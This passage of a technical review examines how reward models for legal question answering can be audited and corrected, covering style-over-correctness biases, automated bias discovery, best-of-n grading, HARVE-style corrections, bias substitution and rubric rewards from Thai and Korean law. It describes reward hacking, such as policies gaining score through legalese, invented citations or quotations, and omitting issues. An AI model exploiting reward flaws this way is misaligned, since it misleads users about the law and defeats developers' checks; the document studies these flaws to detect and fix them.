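So whenever style raises the score more than correctness does on average, the wrong lawyerly answer scores higher than the correct plain one, here by 1.3 to 1.2.

This reward model still gives its highest score to the correct lawyerly answer, so a policy that can state the 21-day rule correctly gains nothing by misstating it. The danger is on questions the policy gets wrong, where it can gain 1.0 in reward by changing its wording, which is easy, or 0.9 by getting the law right, which it may be unable to do.

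### Accuracy and sample size

A benchmark usually reports how often the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one. If every question had the scores above, this reward model would choose correctly in three of the four possible match-ups and fail only when the correct answer was plain and the wrong one lawyerly. Its accuracy would be 100% on a benchmark that matched the two answers in each pair for style, and 90% on one where a tenth of the pairs were the kind it gets wrong. An audit should therefore report accuracy separately for each match-up.

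Real scores vary from question to question. If the correct plain answer scores 0.1 lower than the wrong lawyerly one on average, and the gaps are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, the wrong answer scores higher on about 54% of questions. The table shows how many questions an audit needs for an 80% chance of detecting that such a share differs from half, at the usual 5% significance level.

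| True share of questions on which the wrong lawyerly answer wins | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 782 |
| 54% | about 1,200 |

Showing that a reward model favors formal wording takes far fewer questions than showing that this preference narrowly outweighs correctness. With the same spread, a style effect of 0.85 would show up in about a dozen questions. A developer seldom needs to know whether style narrowly outweighs correctness, since a reward model that picks the wrong answer 46% of the time is hardly better than one that does so 54% of the time. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which is enough to separate a serious problem from a minor one. The 62 to 70 pairs that RewardHackBench has for some of its flaws give a margin of about 12 points. These numbers apply to one kind of legal error, so an auditor who wants separate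 results for deadlines and for burdens of proof needs 200 questions on each.

A language model can write the pairs when correctness isn't at stake. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini wrote two similar answers to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the keyword "AI" and one without. The reward model under suspicion scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs, with a margin of under 3 points. Four outside reward models more often scored the other answer higher, so the answers with the keyword probably weren't just better. A legal auditor can use this check by scoring the same four answers with several reward models, though lawyers would still have to verify the legal content.

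Even a careful four-cell test covers only the errors that its lawyers thought of. It also works poorly for questions without a settled answer. Its short, tidy answers may not resemble the answers the policy generates.

### Regression on existing answers

Regression avoids the artificial answers. The auditor takes answers that models have already written, records their features and fits an equation such as

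$$r_{qj} = \alpha_q + \beta_L L_{qj} + \beta_C C_{qj} + \beta_W W_{qj} + \varepsilon_{qj}$$

where *r* is the score of answer *j* to question *q*, *L* is 1 if the law is right and 0 if it is wrong, *C* is the number of citations, *W* is the length and ε is whatever remains. The constant α differs for each question, so the regression compares answers to the same question and ignores the fact that some questions attract higher scores than others. The coefficient β_C is the difference in score that goes with one more citation when correctness and length are equal. Hou and colleagues' analysis of scientific citations is a close relative, with judges' choices in place of scores.

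This method can cover thousands of answers and many features at once, but a coefficient is not proof of a cause. Suppose cited answers also tend to analyse the problem in more depth, and the regression leaves depth out. The estimate for citations then becomes

$$\hat\beta_C = \beta_C + \beta_D\,\delta$$

where β_D is what the reward model pays for a unit of depth and δ is how much depth rises with each citation, other things being equal. If the model pays nothing for citations and 0.6 for depth, and δ is 0.5, the regression gives citations a coefficient of 0.3. The auditor would report a bias that doesn't exist. A real bias can vanish in the same way, if cited answers tend to have some other feature that lowers the score. Adding depth to the equation helps only if someone can measure it and if the two features sometimes occur apart. Edited answers don't have this problem, because the editor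 adds the citation and leaves the depth alone. It makes sense to use regression to find suspicious features and edits to test them.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2025 AAAI conference, describes an audit that does both. The audit used 160,800 pairs of conversations from a public Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The training data for one model included this dataset, and the training data for the other did not. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every conversation for 19 features. Two were "target" features that the dataset was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive sentiment. Revel and colleagues call each feature's coefficient its imprint.

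The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model that hadn't seen the dataset and 2.09 in the one that had. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first model and 0.81 in the second. Training on the dataset therefore raised the reward for harmlessness, as intended, and lowered the reward for eloquence, but the reward for eloquence was still more than a third of the reward for harmlessness.

In 26% of pairs, the trained model gave a higher score to the answer that people had rejected, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. Some of these disagreements probably come from human labels that were mistaken or close to arbitrary, rather than from flaws in the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both models got right, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong.

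Revel and colleagues then had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The trained model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Changes in positive sentiment significantly predicted the new errors, but changes in eloquence didn't. The regression's finding about eloquence could still hold, because the rewriting test counted reversed preferences rather than score points and used far fewer pairs. But an auditor with only the regression would have worried more about eloquence than the rewriting test justified.

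The labels are the weak point of such an audit in law. GPT-4 Turbo may recognise harmful text well enough, although Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different model assigned them. Legal correctness is much harder to label. If the labelling model mistakes wrong but lawyerly answers for correct ones, the regression will attribute to correctness some of the reward given for style, and the reward model will look better than it is. The correctness labels have to come from lawyers, or at least from a reference answer. The spoilers also have to fit the field, because "eloquence" would lump together terms of art, padding and unjustified confidence.

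### Biases nobody suspected

An auditor working from a list of features can test only for those features, and such lists are incomplete. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five strong reward models and found the known biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with new ones related to answer order and to the writing styles of particular language models. Several recent methods use language models to extend the list.

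*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) begins with the data. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for more than five list items. A program runs every pattern on the dataset and keeps those that appear with one label more often than chance would explain. It then repeats the test on examples set aside earlier, which removes most coincidences. The last stage removes the pattern from individual texts and checks whether a trained model's prediction changes.

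The last stage matters because a pattern can pass the statistical tests without affecting a model. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the tests. The language model BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. One pattern affected neither model, even though it multiplied the odds of one label by ten (an odds ratio of 10).

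Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stages on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, but without a reward model to edit against, so the results describe the benchmark and not any model's behaviour. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals always carried the same label, with an odds ratio of 161. In the factual questions, headings were an informative pattern, and in the questions about staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and layout. In the questions about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. A reward model could evidently score well on parts of this benchmark by relying on surface features.

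A legal team could run the same check on its preference data before training anything. Section signs, "v." between two names, Latin phrases and "pursuant to" are easy to find with a line of code. If the chosen answer had more of them in 65% of pairs, the team would know to look closer. But Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't detect shortcuts that depend on meaning. No simple pattern shows that a case has been overruled or that an answer omits one element of a test.

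Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, start from a reward model's scores. They show a language model several answers to a question with their scores, and ask which features are more common in the high-scoring ones. Other models then rewrite answers with and without each feature, changing as little else as possible. A feature *A* counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score while a capable judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it:

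$$R(A) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5$$

*R* is the average change in score and *J* is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature. The program keeps the most promising candidates, asks for variations on them and tests again. In the final tests, models from three companies write the edits, so that the result doesn't depend on how one model writes.

The target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. The search covered 20 topics, found 17 candidates in seven of them, and confirmed ten on new questions. The strangest, a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics, emerged over several rounds from a single sampled answer with a typing error.

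Another preference is much closer to law. When users asked about plausible events that had never happened, the reward model preferred answers with a short, unsourced quotation attributed to a named official or agency. Wang and colleagues followed up by adding invented but believable details to answers about such events. The details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, but Claude preferred the answers with them in only 15.6% of pairs. A natural next test would be to add an invented quotation from a judge.

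They also found that a reward model's preferences depend on the subject. Bulleted and numbered lists raised the score by 2.30 points in how-to guides but made no difference across a broad mix of questions. A reward model can therefore pass a general audit and still have a bias that appears only with legal questions, so a legal audit should use legal prompts.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for law. First, it proposes features by comparing answers, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments it did best when some answers had the feature and others didn't. If every sampled legal answer is full of case names, the comparison won't identify them as a feature. Second, the judge has to recognise what is wrong. If Claude believed an invented holding, *J* would stay above 0.5 and the program would discard a real bias. Giving the judge the cited sources should help.

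### Explanations that have to pass a test

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. Each explanation names a behaviour, such as "gives the conclusion first". To test the explanation, another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. Further training uses explanations that pass both tests as preferred examples and an equal number of failed explanations as rejected examples.

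He and colleagues evaluated the method on three reward models, using 300 new pairs and three explanations for each. After training, between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed both ways, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. More than half of the trained explainers' explanations were still wrong, or at least unconfirmed, so an auditor has to run the edits even when an explanation is convincing.

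From 50 pairs scored by one 7-billion-parameter model, the method produced six suspected biases, including padding, assertive wording and what He and colleagues call "polished prestige style". They illustrate this style with the kind of rewording that turns plain legal advice into legalese, changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%."

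He and colleagues tested whether the six suspected biases were useful by adding these behaviours to rejected answers and training the reward model on the resulting pairs. Its overall score on RewardHackBench rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the discovered biases. In the benchmark's style category, ordinary data did as well or slightly better for all three reward models. It is reasonable to test legal reward models for a preference for polished style, but this result gives little reason to think that the method has measured how much style matters.

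The method explains differences between two answers, so it won't reveal a flaw that both share, such as a citation to the same overruled case. An explanation like "cites specific authority" could also pass both tests without showing whether the reward model scores real authority differently from invented authority. To find out, the editor would have to add genuine and invented citations separately.

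### Searching for the failures themselves

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, skip the description of a bias and look for answers that get the wrong score. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to guide the search. To find bad answers with high scores, it takes a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers, and steers it one token at a time. At each step, it considers the *k* tokens the policy is most likely to write next and picks the one with the largest value of

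$$r(x, y_{\lt i}, y_i) + \alpha \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{\lt i})$$

The first term is the reward model's score for the answer so far, and the second keeps the text fluent. To find good answers with low scores, REFORM starts from a policy that tends to give good answers and steers it towards low scores instead. An answer counts as a discovery only if it is clearly good but scores low, or clearly bad but scores high.

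Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets about helpfulness and safety, and used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the good answers were still good and the bad ones still bad. REFORM found good answers with low scores more effectively than random changes or prompts built around preset attributes. It did only about as well as those simpler methods at finding bad answers with high scores, which matter most in a legal audit because they include wrong answers with impressive citations.

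The starting point is also harder to get in law. A policy trained on reversed safety preferences will reliably write harmful text, but no available policy reliably states the law correctly, and training one to state it incorrectly would require a large set of trustworthy legal labels. Steering can also change an answer's legal content, for instance by dropping a qualifier that kept a statement accurate, so a lawyer would have to read every answer the search found. The search could still be worthwhile, because it might find combinations of wording that no auditor would think to test.

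*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) presents a method for summarising a whole reward model in words. The method trains a language model to write rubrics, rewarding a rubric when a judge using it gives nearly the same preference probabilities as the reward model. The team applied it to two of OpenAI's reward models, one trained on the preferences of ordinary users and one on those of people who knew OpenAI's policies well.

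The rubric for ordinary users favoured concrete content "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and it also favoured a confident tone. The experts' rubric penalised invented details, and an early version capped the score of any answer with made-up references. These rubrics are a rare published look inside a large laboratory's reward models, and they fit the worry that lay raters reward answers for seeming complete. But the rubric for ordinary users matched only about 76% of the reward model's choices on new pairs. Sodhi and colleagues also warn that one rubric can be too coarse for a varied field such as legal documents. A summary such as "values accuracy" wouldn't show whether the reward model distinguishes a 21-day deadline from a 60-day one.

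### When is a feature spurious?

All these methods can show that a score follows some feature, but they can't show that the score shouldn't follow it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues published an audit procedure that makes this judgment explicit. They studied what people prefer in seven fields, from jokes to public comments on US regulations, and had to decide which predictive features were unrelated to quality.

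The audit has five stages. The first checks that a feature's measurements are stable enough to use. The second tests what is being measured, for example by scrambling the words of each text. Scrambling destroys an argument, so if a measure of "sound argument" still predicts people's preferences afterwards, it must be measuring vocabulary or length. The third stage holds a suspected confounder fixed and checks whether the feature still predicts anything. The fourth removes differences in how the texts were collected, for instance by stripping signatures from all of them. In the fifth, a language model uses the evidence to classify the feature as part of quality or as a side effect of how the texts were collected, chosen or presented.

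Spangher and colleagues call this last decision "an argument rather than a statistic", because the same correlation fits either reading. Their results support this. They declared 68 features spurious, but the statistical tests had flagged only six of those, and the rest depended on the final judgment. The tests can also mislead. A measure of whether a text cites specific statutes survives scrambling because the statutes' names remain, but that doesn't make it spurious.

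Their test on public comments, which predicted which comments led an agency to change its proposed rule, shows how much can depend on the decision. Among the 22 features they declared spurious, the three strongest were the density of technical identifiers, the density of legal citations and professional legal drafting. Removing all 22 lowered the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a successful comment above an unsuccessful one) from 0.624 to 0.569, where 0.5 is random guessing. Removing shuffled features as a placebo lowered it by 0.011. After subtracting the placebo's effect, the declared features accounted for about a third of the model's advantage over chance.

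It is debatable whether legal citations are spurious in this setting. One can argue that they mostly show who could afford a lawyer, or that a comment identifying a conflicting statute gives the agency a good reason to change the rule. A regression can't settle this, and a different auditor could reasonably have kept the feature. Spangher and colleagues treat the figure after removal as a lower bound, because the procedure also removes any real quality that correlates with the removed features.

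An auditor of a legal reward model is in a slightly better position, because law has standards outside the preference data. For each feature, the auditor can write down what would make it part of a good answer and how to test for that, such as the three-version comparison for citations or an everyday paraphrase for formal wording. Lawyers rather than a language model should make these decisions, and they should publish them with the results so that others can object. Even a perfect list would cover only features that someone had measured, so it would leave out any error of law that nobody had noticed.

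### Does correctness rise with the score?

A last kind of audit doesn't need the name of any bias. The auditor takes the policy that is about to be trained, has it write 64 answers to each of 200 legal questions, and scores them all. For each question, the auditor then picks the first answer, the highest-scoring of the first four, the highest-scoring of the first 16 and the highest-scoring of all 64. Lawyers grade these picks without seeing the scores or knowing how much selection lies behind each one. That makes at most 800 answers to grade, and fewer where the same answer wins twice. The results might look like this constructed example:

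| Answers to choose from | Average score | Law correct | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 66% | 68% |
| 16 | 1.9 | 64% | 57% |
| 64 | 2.3 | 55% | 41% |

The reward model's score rises with every row of the table, but legal correctness improves only up to four answers, and the citations get worse from the start. With 200 questions, the fall from 66% to 55% is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The reward model is therefore useful for choosing among a few answers but harmful for choosing among many, and the citations are the first place for a developer to look for the reason.

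The grading has to be independent of the reward, unlike Sahoo and Shenk's diagnostic, which shared the reward's features. Citations can first be checked against a database, but people have to look up any sources missing from it and read the ones it contains. Lawyers should grade legal correctness separately, with the relevant statutes in front of them, or polished writing may sway their grades as it does the reward model's scores.

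This audit can reveal a bias that no one has described, including one caused by several features together. It doesn't identify the cause, so a bad result is a reason to go back to testing edited answers. It also misses mistakes that the graders would make too, and it is of little use for questions on which good lawyers disagree.

Its other limit is how far selection can push a policy. Choosing the best of *n* answers moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most

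$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 3.2 for 64 answers and only 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning can go further. A trick that appears in one answer in 10,000 would turn up in about one of the 200 batches, too rarely for anyone to notice, but training could make it common. The auditor should therefore have lawyers grade fresh answers from several points during training too, at a cost of 200 more answers each time.

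## Which remedies work, and what do they leave exposed?

Several methods make a reward model less likely to reward a known flaw, but nobody seems to have trained a legal policy on a reward model corrected this way and then checked its answers. There is more evidence for rewards that compare an answer with the relevant law or a court's reasoning. Researchers have trained legal policies with them, and the answers improved in some respects but got worse in others.

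### Subtracting a flaw from the reward model

HARVE, the repair that Liu and colleagues published along with RewardHackBench, changes only the weights in the last step of a scalar reward model. These weights, *w*, are called the reward head, and the internal representation they apply to, *h*, is called the hidden state. HARVE works as follows:

1. Using the pairs reserved for this purpose (about 20 per flaw), pick the three or four professional flaws on which the reward model does worst.
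2. For each flaw, keep only the pairs that fool the model, which means that it scores the flawed answer higher.
3. In each of these pairs, subtract the hidden state of the sound answer from that of the flawed one. Average the differences to get a direction for the flaw.
4. Remove from the reward head whatever lies along these directions.

The last step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where *P* picks out the part of *w* that lies along the flaw directions and α sets the strength. Suppose there is one direction, and the reward head pays 0.6 points for each unit of it. With α at 1, the new reward head pays nothing. With α at 1.25 it pays −0.15, so the model now penalises what it used to reward. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each of the eight reward models, and all eight values were above 1, with the highest at 2.5.

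HARVE reportedly raised the gold-preference rate on the targeted flaws by 21.1 points on average, although the rows of the results table imply about 24. Fine-tuning on the same pairs mixed with general preference data helped much less. HARVE requires no training, yet it reportedly beat the better of two such fine-tuning attempts by 13.7 points.

The side effects were mostly small. Liu and colleagues write that scores on the other flaws rose for all eight models, but their table shows falls of up to 1.9 points for three of them. GRM gained the most on the targeted flaws, rising from 46% to 83%, but fell from 36% to 29% on difficult mathematics pairs from another benchmark, RM-Bench. Most models improved on RM-Bench overall, but Liu and colleagues had used it to help choose α, so it isn't an independent test.

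In one experiment, removing only a general style direction, found by comparing long answers with short ones, lowered the average score on targeted flaws by 0.8 points, while removing the full flaw directions raised it by 16.7. A legal team that removed only a general style direction from its reward model might therefore gain very little.

For legal answers, strengths above 1 could make the edited model penalise genuine citations. This could happen if many pairs are like the one about mould and heating, where only the flawed answer has citations, because the direction for fake authority would then partly represent the presence of any citations. The three-version comparison would reveal this. Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy on the edited models or use them for best-of-*n* selection, so the effect on a policy's answers is unknown. The method needs access to the model's weights and doesn't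 directly apply to judges that write out a verdict.

### New training pairs and probes

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead, using counterfactual data augmentation. They took preference pairs in which neither answer contained a given feature, such as jargon, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. Fine-tuning on these pairs trains the reward model not to score an answer higher just because it has the feature. The length-balanced legal pairs described earlier have a similar purpose.

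With this training, the share of test pairs on which the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement about jargon, the closest of the five features to legalese, fell by 17.1 percentage points. But disagreement about lists and similar layouts rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. People often like lists, and the models had already chosen them about as often as people did, so the training overcorrected.

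The same overcorrection could happen with citations, which readers have good reasons to want. If every added citation appears in a rejected answer, the reward model will learn to penalize citations. A legal version of the method would also need pairs in which the chosen answer has a supporting citation and the rejected one has either no citation or one that doesn't support the claim.

Mechanistic reward shaping, the method that Fein and colleagues propose, is mathematically close to HARVE. They average the hidden states of answers with a feature and of answers without it, and take the difference as the feature's direction *p*, rescaled to length 1. Then they remove that direction from the hidden state before the model computes the score. For a linear reward head,

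$$w \cdot \left(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\right) = \left(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\right) \cdot h$$

so removing the direction from the hidden state has the same effect as removing it from the reward head. The main difference is in the examples. HARVE uses pairs that fooled the model, whereas Fein and colleagues compare answers that are equally correct, such as a short and a long solution to the same problem.

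They tested the length correction by having five reward models each choose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem. Among answers to the same problem, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. On the general benchmark RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Their correction for uncertainty is more relevant to legal hedges. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and the correction reduced this penalty in all five models. However, a direction learned from that phrase may favour any disclaimer. It could raise the score of "Laws vary, so consult an attorney" as much as the score of "If a federal agency is a party, you have 60 days."

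The method failed on sycophancy because Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce the reward for agreeing with a mistaken user without also reducing the reward for agreeing with a correct one, or causing some other harm. Whether a citation supports a claim is probably also a harder case, because it depends on what the source says, while the presence of a citation is a simple feature of the text.

### When one correction feeds another bias

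Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, raise the main objection to all such corrections. A policy still tries to maximise its score after developers remove one bias, so it may turn to another. Their analysis compares two policies, π trained on the original reward and π′ trained on the corrected one, and measures two changes:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j] \qquad \Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]$$

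Here φ_j is another spurious feature that the developers didn't correct for, and *R* is the true reward. The result of a correction depends on both.

| | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| True reward stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| True reward falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

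The definition of "substitution" is broader than the word suggests because it includes changes in either direction. If removing a reward for citations also made the policy use less legalese, and the true reward rose, the result would still count as a contaminated success in the table.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always tell these outcomes apart, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. In their construction, the same correction with identical test results leads to success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, depending on which of four policies training starts from. They also prove that measuring the trained policies is enough to distinguish the four outcomes, provided that the tester tracks all the relevant spurious features. The first proof shows that the problem can occur but doesn't show how often it does.

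In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four runs at each setting. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 points cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions also fell, from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

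Without the length penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused both the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence. It is less clear that confidence replaced length because it increased the reward. The rise in confidence is small, and shorter answers may be less accurate because they leave less room for reasoning. Sycophancy didn't change significantly, even though a separate test of eight models found that answers siding with a person at fault were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A correlation between two features therefore doesn't guarantee that penalising one will increase the other.

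Lamparth and colleagues also retested an earlier length correction. Across pooled answers to all questions, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-*n* compares answers to the same question, and in that comparison the correction left the four strongest reward models favouring shorter answers. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length bias, whichever direction that bias had taken. With one reward model, accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 points. The method by Fein and colleagues did better, improving results with four of the five reward models.

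Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve reported better results from the policy but didn't track a stated set of other biases.

### Correcting a legal reward for citations alone

A constructed example shows what could happen in law. Suppose that the reward pays 0.8 points per unit of citations, 0.5 for legalese and 0.5 for sound law. If the three features follow a Gaussian distribution in the starting policy's answers, ideal training with a KL penalty of weight β shifts their averages by

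$$\frac{\Sigma w}{\beta}$$

where *w* holds the three payments and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the features. Let β and each variance be 1. Citations and legalese compete for space, so their correlation is −0.3. Careful answers tend to cite more, so citations and sound law have a correlation of 0.2. Legalese and sound law are unrelated.

| Change in the average | Citations | Legalese | Sound law |
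|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | +0.75 | +0.26 | +0.66 |
| Payment for citations removed | −0.05 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

The correction stops the growth in citations but nearly doubles the growth in legalese. It also reduces the gain in sound law, because rewarding citations had indirectly favoured careful answers. The correction is therefore harmful if the true reward depends only on sound law.

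With a different starting policy, where citations and legalese have a correlation of +0.3, the same correction would reduce the growth in legalese from 0.74 to 0.50. The reward model is identical in both cases, so testing it on a fixed set of answers can't predict which outcome the correction will produce.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward on at least two unrelated starting policies, using best-of-*n* or a short training run, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy each time. A developer of a legal model would also measure citations, legalese and correctness as graded by lawyers. Even so, such a test can't rule out a shift to a feature that nobody measured. In the example, it would be better to reward only citations that support the answer, which requires a reward that can check them.

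### Checking citations against the supplied law

Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards*, built a reward that checks part of this. Their policy receives a question with about ten sections of Thai law, then writes its reasoning, an answer and a list of the sections it relied on. If the format is wrong or the list includes a section that wasn't supplied, the whole reward is zero. An answer that passes gets fixed points for this, plus a score for how well its list matches the correct one:

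$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*P* is the share of cited sections that are correct, and *R* is the share of correct sections that the answer cites. If only one of ten sections is correct and the policy cites them all, *P* is 0.1, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.18. Padding the list therefore lowers the score, whereas repeating genuine statutes raised the reward in the experiment described earlier.

Another part of the reward compares the answer with a reference answer. One version uses an embedding model, which turns the two texts into lists of numbers, and measures how similar the lists are. In the other, Qwen2.5-72B judges whether the answer covers the reference and whether the two contradict each other. A longer preprint, *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025), puts the cost of a training run at about $85 with the embedding model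 and $216 with the judge.

They trained three 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on questions about the financial and commercial laws covered in training, and on harder tax rulings that training did not cover. The table shows the results for one of the models, OpenThaiGPT1.5. GPT-4o scored each answer on how much of the reference answer it covered.

| Training | Citation *F*₁, familiar laws | Coverage, familiar laws | Citation *F*₁, tax | Coverage, tax |
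|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 0.556 | 0.185 | 0.337 |
| Supervised training | 0.561 | 0.593 | 0.104 | 0.327 |
| GRPO, citations only | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.166 | 0.313 |
| GRPO, citations and similarity | 0.702 | 0.721 | 0.248 | 0.250 |
| GRPO, citations and judge | 0.720 | 0.668 | 0.209 | 0.367 |

On familiar laws, GRPO with either full reward raised the citation score by 63% to 90% across the three models. In the tax results, citations improved in the two models that had additional training on Thai text and got worse in the third, and some scores varied a lot between test runs.

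Rewarding citations alone taught the policy to choose the right sections but not to answer better. Its citation score on familiar laws rose by 56%, but coverage fell slightly and its answers contradicted the reference more often. Adding the similarity reward helped with familiar laws, but on tax questions coverage fell to 0.250 even as citations improved. The preprint reports almost no correlation between similarity and answer quality on those questions.

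Models with similar citation scores can also differ greatly in quality. With the judge's reward, OpenThaiGPT1.5 slightly outscored GPT-4o on citations to familiar laws (0.720 against 0.714) but scored much lower on coverage (0.668 against 0.852).

Misgrounded citations can still earn full marks under the citation checks, because the policy lists its sources separately and the reward doesn't depend on which sentence each one supports. The wrong answer to the tenant could list section 1950.5, which would be among the supplied sections and on the correct list, and still give the deadline as 60 days. Only the comparison with the reference answer could catch the error, and changing 21 to 60 might barely affect an embedding model's similarity score. Since the text of every supplied section is already available, a developer could have a judge check each sentence against the section it cites. The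 Thai experiments didn't include such a check.

### Turning judgments into rubrics

A rubric can reward more of the reasoning than a list of sources can. Rubrics that judges wrote for themselves didn't generally help on the Chinese benchmark. The rubrics in LEGIT, the dataset from *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, come instead from 24,406 Korean court judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each issue. In one case, an insurer must pay for a death only if the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external, so the issue of payment branches into those three conditions.

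The policy receives the facts and the claim and must predict the court's order. A correct prediction earns 5 out of 10 points. If the tree has *N* issues below the main claim, the answer earns 2/*N* points for each issue it mentions and another 3/*N* if it reaches the court's conclusion on that issue.

To validate the scoring, two groups of Korean lawyers independently checked answers to 44 cases containing 300 issues. Their scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure read like kappa) of 0.87. Closed models from OpenAI and Google reached 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, while the open Gemma 3 4B reached 0.20. In an issue-by-issue comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash was more lenient than the lawyers and sometimes accepted a similar but legally different concept.

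This shows lawyers can apply the rubrics consistently, but they weren't asked whether the trees contained every important issue. The researchers corrected the 300 test cases by hand and left the training cases as the language model had written them. In a sample of 50 training cases, they judged 92% fully answerable from the extracted facts.

After GRPO training with the LEGIT score as the reward, Gemma 3 4B predicted more orders correctly and reached more correct conclusions on individual issues, but it covered fewer issues. Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and cases improved all three measures, adding about 0.4 points to the total.

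Coverage may have fallen because a mistake on one issue can lead to the wrong order, even though mentioning an issue can only add points directly. With six issues, mentioning one that the model would get wrong earns 0.33 points. If doing so lowers the chance of a correct order by more than about 7 percentage points, leaving the issue out earns more on average. The researchers offer a similar explanation, though they didn't test it separately. The result matters because missing elements are among the flaws that scalar reward models detect worst, and here a reward based on real judgments made omissions more common.

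A policy could also earn coverage points by naming issues without analysing them. For example, it could write "One must consider whether the accident was external" without applying that condition to the death. This policy evidently didn't learn to do so on a large scale, since its coverage fell, but a longer run or a larger weight on coverage could change that. Requiring the answer to identify the facts that satisfy or defeat each condition would make the points harder to earn.

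LEGIT doesn't score citations, so an answer could invent a precedent without losing points. The researchers left citations out because correct ones would often have been marked wrong. They found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers associated with the same rule, while any one judgment cited only one or two.

### A small commercial test

Scale AI, a company that sells AI training services, describes a similar approach in an undated promotional post. Its rubrics have 7 to 20 items, each labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge model uses the rubric and the true outcome to give the answer one overall score instead of adding up points.

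The company trained Qwen3-4B on 51 cases and tested it on 41. The model's score for predicting the winner rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, compared with 76.92% for GPT-4.1 without this training. These percentages match 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39, so the trained model probably beat GPT-4.1 by one case. The post doesn't report whether citations or legal reasoning improved, although the rubric covers both, and leaves robustness to reward hacking for future work.

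One of its example cases is about whether a company that counts shops' inventory with its own software provides "electronic data processing", which West Virginia exempts from sales tax. One rubric item gives credit for mentioning the court's analysis of the company's equipment and software. A policy could satisfy it without explaining why the equipment matters. Another item gives credit for explaining that the "true object" of the service was counting inventory, which is harder to fake because the answer has to connect the test to the facts. An overall score may stop a policy from making up for a missing argument with many easy points, as the policy in the medical study did, but it also makes it harder to see what the judge rewarded.

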